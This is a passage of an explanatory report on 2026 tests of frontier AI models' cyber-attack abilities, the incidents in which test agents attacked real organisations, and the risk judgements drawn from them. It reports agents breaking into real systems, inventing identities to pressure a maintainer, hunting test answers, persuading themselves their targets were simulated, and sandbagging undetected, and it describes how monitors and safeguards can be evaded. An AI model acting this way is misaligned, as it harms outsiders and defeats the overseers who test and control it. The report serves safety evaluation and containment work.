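Irregular's results suggest that the ability to avoid detection was improving more slowly than other skills. On its separate short tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 51% of attempts at evading defences and GPT-6 Astra in 52%, while the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Still, these were short tasks, and an agent that knew a security team was watching might work more quietly.

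Zero Energy also differed from a real network in other ways. AISI had to switch off one Windows security feature that didn't work well with the software running the simulated machines, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Not all of these differences make the test easier, since a larger network takes longer to understand but also offers more ways in. AISI also cut off internet access, so the agents couldn't look anything up.

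AISI also tested the models without their safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve them.

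### Real systems with no planted flaw

In FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on current products, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some challenges require the agent to find a new flaw, and others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic setup.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
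| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% |

The improvement is too large to dismiss as luck. The difficulty labels are less convincing, because Irregular had to predict the difficulty and its predictions matched the models' results poorly below the elite level. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones.

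Results on FrontierCyber are hard to predict because nobody knows in advance whether the product has a flaw that would achieve the objective. Unlike in a CTF, where a failed agent has missed a flaw that was there, a failure doesn't always show a lack of skill, and a perfect score may be impossible.

The zero success rate at the elite level is also weaker evidence if there were few challenges. No successes in 10 challenges would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%, while no successes in 60 would be compatible with one of up to about 6%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

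That conclusion is compatible with the same model's success on Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened. An agent attacking a network may find a way forward through any of its many machines and connections, but it has fewer alternatives when attacking a well-protected phone or browser. The models tested on Zero Energy also started with more access than AISI intended.

Evaluators can also test models on a system they own. AISI did this with a trial version of its cloud platform, where nobody had planted a flaw. One model found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data and work. The model's tokens cost less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Such a test is realistic and directly useful to the owner, but results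 from one system don't show how often a model would succeed on others.

Success with planted flaws may be poor evidence of success with unknown ones. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on planted flaws in a small section of code and unknown flaws in a much larger one. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* bases its scores on network traffic and machine logs, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming success. All nine models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw but zero on a genuine flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The zero scores don't reflect a limit on language models in general, since GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in Irregular's tests.

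### When models solve everything

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two of the three areas covered by Irregular's short tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85% in those areas, which left little room for improvement. The change was much clearer on FrontierCyber, where the success rate more than doubled.

Saturation can also hide how much a high score depends on old material. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorisation may explain part of the drop, and the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, but the two scores alone aren't enough to separate these effects.

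Forecasts also become less reliable. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. They solved so much of the test set that AISI could no longer estimate their limit precisely, because a model that completes the longest available tasks might also complete tasks several times as long.

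AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and two models solved it the first time they tried. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The success rate already can't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 36% of the time its predecessor's did and cost 39% as much.

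## Keeping tested agents away from real systems

The agents that took over Zero Energy had no internet access. In July 2026, some agents in an earlier AISI test used their internet access to target real people. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

### How a test becomes an attack

In this kind of test, an evaluator tells an agent to break into something. The instructions often leave the method open, because the evaluator wants to see what the agent can work out. The developer's filters are often turned off too. If the agent's machine can reach the internet, little except the agent's judgement keeps the attack inside the practice network.

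That judgement is unreliable because evaluators make their targets look real. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic points out that a realistic system doesn't clearly show a model that it has left the simulation. In one test it describes, an invented company had the same name as a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. The evaluators could have avoided the confusion by checking the name, but Claude would still have had access to the internet.

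### The incident at AISI

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving one of its testing systems. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later. AISI had been using seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

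| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The counts make Mythos 5 look much worse than the other models, but they are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave by itself, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind, so one bad run may have led to others.

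In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they rely on. It tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent messages and files to real people. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in a purpose-built isolated environment.

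AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Those people had not agreed to take part in a test, so the lack of harm is weak evidence that AISI's precautions at the time were adequate.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this access was standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but the legal news service Out-Law notes that they also had no instructions about what they were forbidden to do online.

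### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents it was testing had reached the internet despite its efforts to prevent this, and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. An internal research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

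OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account of the damage. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, they caused an outage and took control of a group of research computers, though OpenAI says customer data was not affected. The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct flag, which was all that OpenAI's marking software required.

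An early warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the May behavior was, and the tests resumed.

Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected developers of using such incidents to advertise their products. That is hard to believe in the Hugging Face case, because the company reported the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

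Anthropic's models did not have to get past anything. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had left a connection open. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations in total:

- At one company, Claude took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three.
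- In another test, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the site's own security software removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to go further into that company's systems.
- In the third case, Claude scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.

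Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even at that rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect some real break-ins. The first search also missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe.

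In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company had found Claude submitting real forms and working around website restrictions during both tests and internal use. Submitting a form is much less serious than breaking into a company, but someone outside the test still has to deal with the submission.

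### Can evaluators rely on the model to stop?

Anthropic saw some reason for optimism in how its models reacted to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in the July disclosure, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

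AISI's later experiments are less encouraging. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July test in simulation, where researchers could watch the model without putting anyone at risk. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

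Newer models are not always more cautious. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model might behave differently on the real internet, but evaluators can't safely test this there.

Clearer instructions are easy to write and may help. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were part of the test. However, a model that attacks after acknowledging that real people would be harmed may also ignore a rule about which systems it can touch. AISI (2026) concluded in October that the test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves.

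### Changes to the test environment

After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had made three changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

First, AISI now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access, and it uses detailed network controls to limit what the agent can reach. It already used such controls in its other evaluations, but had left them out of its cyber ranges.

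The second was live monitoring, which can flag or block an action outside the test's scope during the run. All three organisations' incidents were discovered late.

| Tests run by | First known action against an outside system | Discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | A general security alert |
| OpenAI | 9 July 2026 | 19 July 2026 | A general security alert |
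| Anthropic | January 2026 | July and August 2026 | A review of old transcripts |

AISI stopped its agents within an hour of learning about them, but they had already been active for three days. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

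Live monitoring has weaknesses too. Evaluators often use a second model to read the agent's actions and written reasoning. An agent that gives bad reasons for thinking its targets are simulated may mislead this second model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

Third, AISI changed how it designs its tests. Evaluators now assume that a capable agent may go beyond its task, and they limit in advance what it could do outside that task. They also check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

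OpenAI's figures suggest that these checks matter. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. The hardest tasks also gave agents the most time and reason to look for help, so the figures don't prove that impossible tasks cause misbehaviour. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Evaluators who test current products for unknown flaws can't promise that a solution exists, but they can let the agent stop and report that it has failed.

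#### The Australian guidance

In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published guidance for anyone who runs such tests. *Securing AI testing environments* covers agents that can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests in which evaluators have reduced a model's safeguards. It recommends four main precautions against an agent that exceeds its task:

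- Threat modelling: before the test, evaluators work out how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Limited permissions: the agent gets only the access that the test requires.
- Short-lived credentials: passwords and digital keys expire soon, and operators can cancel them quickly if the agent misuses them.
- Tested shutdown: operators practise isolating the systems and stopping the test, so they know that the procedure works before they need it.

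The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and says evaluators should learn from earlier incidents. AISI's incident shows why threat modelling has to cover risks to outsiders as well as to the evaluator's own systems. The barrier between the agents and AISI's systems held, but AISI had not anticipated that agents with permission to download tools would use the same connection to approach strangers.

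Threat modelling should also include the company that supplies the test. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. Anthropic says that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs as they ran, would have revealed the problem sooner. Such a check is more reliable than an assurance from the other company, and takes much less work than reading 141,006 transcripts afterwards.

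### What an offline test loses

The most cautious option is an air gap, which means running the model on equipment with no physical link to the internet or other systems. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, says this "isn't optional anymore" (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). A developer can do this with its own models, but it is harder for outside evaluators if the model runs on the developer's servers, because they need some connection to use it.

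OpenAI has moved its training and testing towards offline environments with several layers of isolation. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers and that the models found new paths to the internet. A virtual barrier that stopped last year's models may therefore not stop the next one, so evaluators need to test it again whenever they test a stronger model.

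Testing offline is less realistic, because real attackers can download tools, read manuals and look up recently published flaws. An agent without these may fail because it lacks something any attacker could find in a minute, so its failure doesn't establish an upper bound on the model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success does establish a lower bound, because the model can do at least that much.

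A good offline score is still strong evidence of a model's ability to attack. The two Astra models took over the Zero Energy range without internet access, so testers don't need to connect them to learn that they can attack such a network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same range is harder to interpret, because online information might have helped it.

Evaluators can recover some of the realism by putting copies of common tools and manuals inside the range. But they have to guess which ones an agent will need, and an unexpected method may require a tool they didn't include. Tests of deception also need stand-ins for real people, such as the simulated employees in Irregular's scenarios.

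Internet access can also make a score less accurate. An agent that finds a published solution may get full marks for a problem it could not have solved itself. OpenAI's agents broke into another company to look for one. In July, AISI said it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. An agent without internet access can't look up a solution, though it may still remember one.

For many tests, an internet connection adds considerable risk and may not improve the measurement. The case for one is strongest when a model has done badly offline, the missing resources could plausibly explain why, and a higher score would change a decision about its release. Even then, access to a short list of approved sites may be enough. Evaluators should report what the agent could reach, because failure with every tool an attacker has is much better evidence of safety than failure offline.

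## From test results to a judgement of risk

A model's score on practice networks doesn't measure how many real networks it could take over. To judge the risk, evaluators also need to know who can get the model, how many of them will use it for attacks and what each attempt costs. They need to know how well the likely targets defend themselves and how much damage a successful attack would do.

In an invented example, few people can get Model A, which often succeeds. Anyone can download Model B, which usually fails.

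| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who could obtain it | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of them who use it | 10% | 2% |
| Attempts by each user | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate against real targets | 40% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 400 | 1,000 |
| Average damage per success | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Total damage | $40 million | $10 million |

Model B leads to more break-ins, but Model A leads to more damage. A test estimates at best one row of the table, the success rate, and only on practice targets. To get from total damage to uplift, evaluators would also have to subtract the damage the same attackers would have done without the model. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if all five were twice as high as they should be, the total would be 32 times too high.

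### The critique of 2025

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in 2025 that researchers were treating success rates as evidence of risk. They saw a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI system. More than 7,700 papers on fooling image classifiers cite one early study of the subject, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of criminals doing harm with the technique these papers mostly study.

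One proposal is to examine what would make attackers adopt a model. They might adopt it because it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. The damage would then depend on who adopted the model, whether it made new kinds of attack possible and whether it enabled people who could not attack before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions based on ATT&CK and put them to the chatbots GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered 90 to 99% of the questions, refusing the rest, and got 33 to 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. A chatbot saved attackers some time but did not let them work on a much larger scale, and attackers still needed technical knowledge to use its answers.

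They also said they would be more worried by a much more accurate model with no safety training that anyone could download, or by a freely available tool that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack.

The main objection to Lukošiūtė and Swanda's approach is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should track many of them as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers have limited time and need a way to set priorities.

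### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Developers have to decide how to protect a model long before anyone can estimate the damage it might do, so they base the decision largely on capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

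On 1 September 2026, less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule this out, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Apart from Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the company gave this evidence:

- On a rebuilt version of that test, with 20 severe and more recent flaws, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days along the way.
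- In an assessment led by experts, it built a full attack on a hardened browser, broke out of the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer.
- In a hardened operating system, it combined several new flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, after deciding that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. The threshold therefore set the conditions for the release. The decision depended as much on how well the safeguards worked as on what the model could do, and OpenAI judged both itself.

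To protect against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added filters and applied stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. It also monitors the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task automatically, to guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself. The company encrypted its stored copies of the model because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back one large training run until 28 August.

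The evidence about unauthorised actions is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised a week after the release, warns that the absence of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

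Low scores may also become harder to trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. Nobody has shown that it does this unprompted, but a developer that uses a low score to justify skipping protections would need to check whether the model had underperformed on purpose.

#### Irregular's result on hardened targets

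Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict a rating that OpenAI reserves for models that can attack hardened systems.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Irregular tested a browser with its isolation switched off, while OpenAI's experts reported a complete attack on one with its isolation switched on. Irregular's hardest challenges test attacks on individual products, which mainly concern the first part of OpenAI's definition. Zero Energy, where Astra was given only a goal and crossed a whole network, is closer to the second part. According to Constantin, AISI said those results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

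The rest of the difference between the two conclusions depends on what "hardened" means, and the word has no agreed definition. A system can be much better protected than most and still be easier to attack than Irregular's hardest targets. If OpenAI's definition includes such systems, both conclusions can be true. But OpenAI's published examples of complete attacks cover only one browser and one operating system, so outsiders have to trust its judgement that Astra could attack "many" hardened systems. To check that judgement, they would also need to know how much the experts guided the model, because OpenAI's definition requires success without human intervention.

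Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded from Zero Energy that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards. It expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* also quotes the NCSC as cautioning that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. This judgement is more useful to a company than the word "Critical", because the company can check whether it meets the official standards.

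### What users can obtain

An ordinary customer gets less help from Astra than these results suggest. AISI tested it with the safeguards off, and OpenAI's published cyber scores come from the version for vetted users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, the public could use Astra for defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but not for creating exploits. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced abilities, and planned to extend that access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

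In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. So 8.5% got past Astra, compared with 41% for the older model. Suppose an attacker makes five attempts and each has the same independent chance of success. The chance that at least one gets through is:

Astra: 1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

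GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 0.59⁵ ≈ 0.93, or 93%

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from each refusal or lose the account after the second one. One harmful answer is also far from a completed attack, which may need dozens of them.

The comparison probably exaggerates Astra's improvement. According to OpenAI's system card, other models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do worse. OpenAI took the sensible precaution of getting half of the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training. The tests also left out the released product's filters, which would probably stop some of the requests that the model did not refuse.

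A refusal rate applies only to the setup tested. The Next Web reports that in Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, but a version of that model tuned for cybersecurity carried it out.

### Open-weight models

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Its developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its tendency to refuse requests by training it a little more.

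In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shortly before Moonshot planned to release the weights. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since released them.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
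|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest models, but it took over the whole practice network in one of its ten attempts. Its true success rate could be from about 2% to 40%, by the Wilson formula. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

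AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the table compares the models' capabilities rather than the help the public can get from them. A person who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may get more help with an attack from a weaker open model that doesn't refuse.

The delay before open models catch up gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, estimates this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2's lag was four months on short tasks and almost seven on ranges. Kimi K3 fits the same pattern, since its average of 17 steps on The Last Ones was close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, reached with the same token budget.

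AISI warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps closed models made in April 2026. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC nevertheless expects that in 2027 open models will reach roughly the capability seen on Zero Energy. Adding AISI's estimated lag to Astra's release date gives January to April 2027.

Open models can also be very cheap to run. A 100-million-token run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model from seven months earlier. But an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, and many real targets are easier to attack than AISI's range.

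### Attacks in late 2026

For most of the year, officials saw great advances in AI but no matching increase in attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, officials were still waiting for a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

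Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software built by professionals for authorised testing. The agency found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they were also noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. The finding that attackers used old weaknesses helps reconcile the two November reports, because such attacks can increase without any rise in the use of newly discovered flaws.

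The FBI followed with a public warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that campaigns using AI had targeted governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI described a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks".

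ARTEX is an open-source testing tool that attackers began to misuse within weeks of its release in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, such tools automate the work from reconnaissance to data theft, while people still choose the targets and supervise. Under the three levels of human involvement, most of this is co-orchestration, with the software doing a very large share of the work.

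The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, and the NCSC published no figure for its "marked rise". Investigators who have just learned to recognise these tools will also find more of them. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet reached 8,427. About 90% were first seen after GitHub stopped hosting the code. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the count measures the tool's spread rather than the number of attackers.

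These reports are good evidence that attackers have adopted agents, but weak evidence about the total harm, and they don't show that the strongest models caused the increase. In its explanation, the NCSC points to cheap models and poorly protected targets, which tests of the hardest challenges barely measure.

### How much of the critique survives

The factors that Lukošiūtė and Swanda listed can now be applied to agents.

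| Factor | Chatbots, as judged in 2025 | Agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No large saving | Cheap to run |
| Scale | No dramatic increase | Fast, thorough and able to run at scale |
| Skill needed | Somewhat less | Less, though people choose targets and supervise |
| Evading defences | No change | Noisy and easy to detect |
| Who uses it | Many kinds of attacker, including state groups | Criminals and state-sponsored groups |
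| New kinds of attack | None | None of the exploited weaknesses were new |
| More attackers | No large increase | Unknown |

Their main argument has held up well. The NCSC saw more attacks of familiar kinds, whereas someone who had looked only at the hardest tests might have expected new methods used against well-protected systems. Cost and scale explain what the NCSC saw better than a test score does. Both developments they feared have also partly happened, with open models such as Kimi K3 and free tools such as ARTEX.

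Their conclusion that the risk was moderate applied to chatbots that were right about half the time. It has not held up for AI in general, though they never meant it to. The objection about early warning also looks stronger than it did in 2025. Tests showed a jump in agents' abilities in April 2026, and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September. This is only one case, and attackers seem to have used cheaper models than those that showed the jump. Still, an organisation that started preparing in April would have had about five months before attacks rose.

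The critique also applies to the evidence on harm. Without a count of attacks from before agents became common, nobody can say how much of the increase agents caused. Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked evaluators to provide such baselines and include costs. AISI now reports the cost of its runs, but a baseline for real attacks would have to come from the agencies that investigate them.

### A sceptical reading of Mythos

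In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos model. It considered how well the model finds flaws separately from how well it writes exploits for known flaws, because most tests measure exploit writing.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Sceptics who had found the two models equally good had often compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or used tests that both models had nearly saturated.

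The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help find them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it first. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The curl project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

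Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws might come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This can matter a lot in practice because human review is a bottleneck.

Later results make it harder to attribute progress to spending alone. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same set of current products, and Astra found several zero-days that the older model had missed. At equal prices per token, Astra's successful runs were much cheaper. This suggests that newer models find flaws that earlier ones don't, though it does not settle the argument about Mythos Preview.

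### Gains for defenders

A flaw that a model finds can go to the software's maintainers instead of an attacker. Epoch AI cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which reported completing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks with the latest models. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Both companies had early access through Anthropic, so they may not be typical users. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

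Tests can't yet show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Of the roughly fifteen tests in Epoch AI's index, only one is explicitly about defence, and it measures whether a model can turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC suggest that models could also help defenders strengthen their systems, but evaluators would need to measure how much faster real teams become.

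Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker whose agent crashes a machine can move on to the next victim, but a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong machine may harm its patients. The hospital therefore has good reason to keep a person in charge, which slows its response. Safeguards can also slow defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's extra checks may sometimes pause or stop legitimate security work.

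Finding a flaw helps only if people install the fix. In a blog post quoted by The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Each update can also show attackers where the flaw was, and models have made it much faster to turn that information into an exploit. In December the NCSC advised organisations to update internet-connected systems within hours instead of days.
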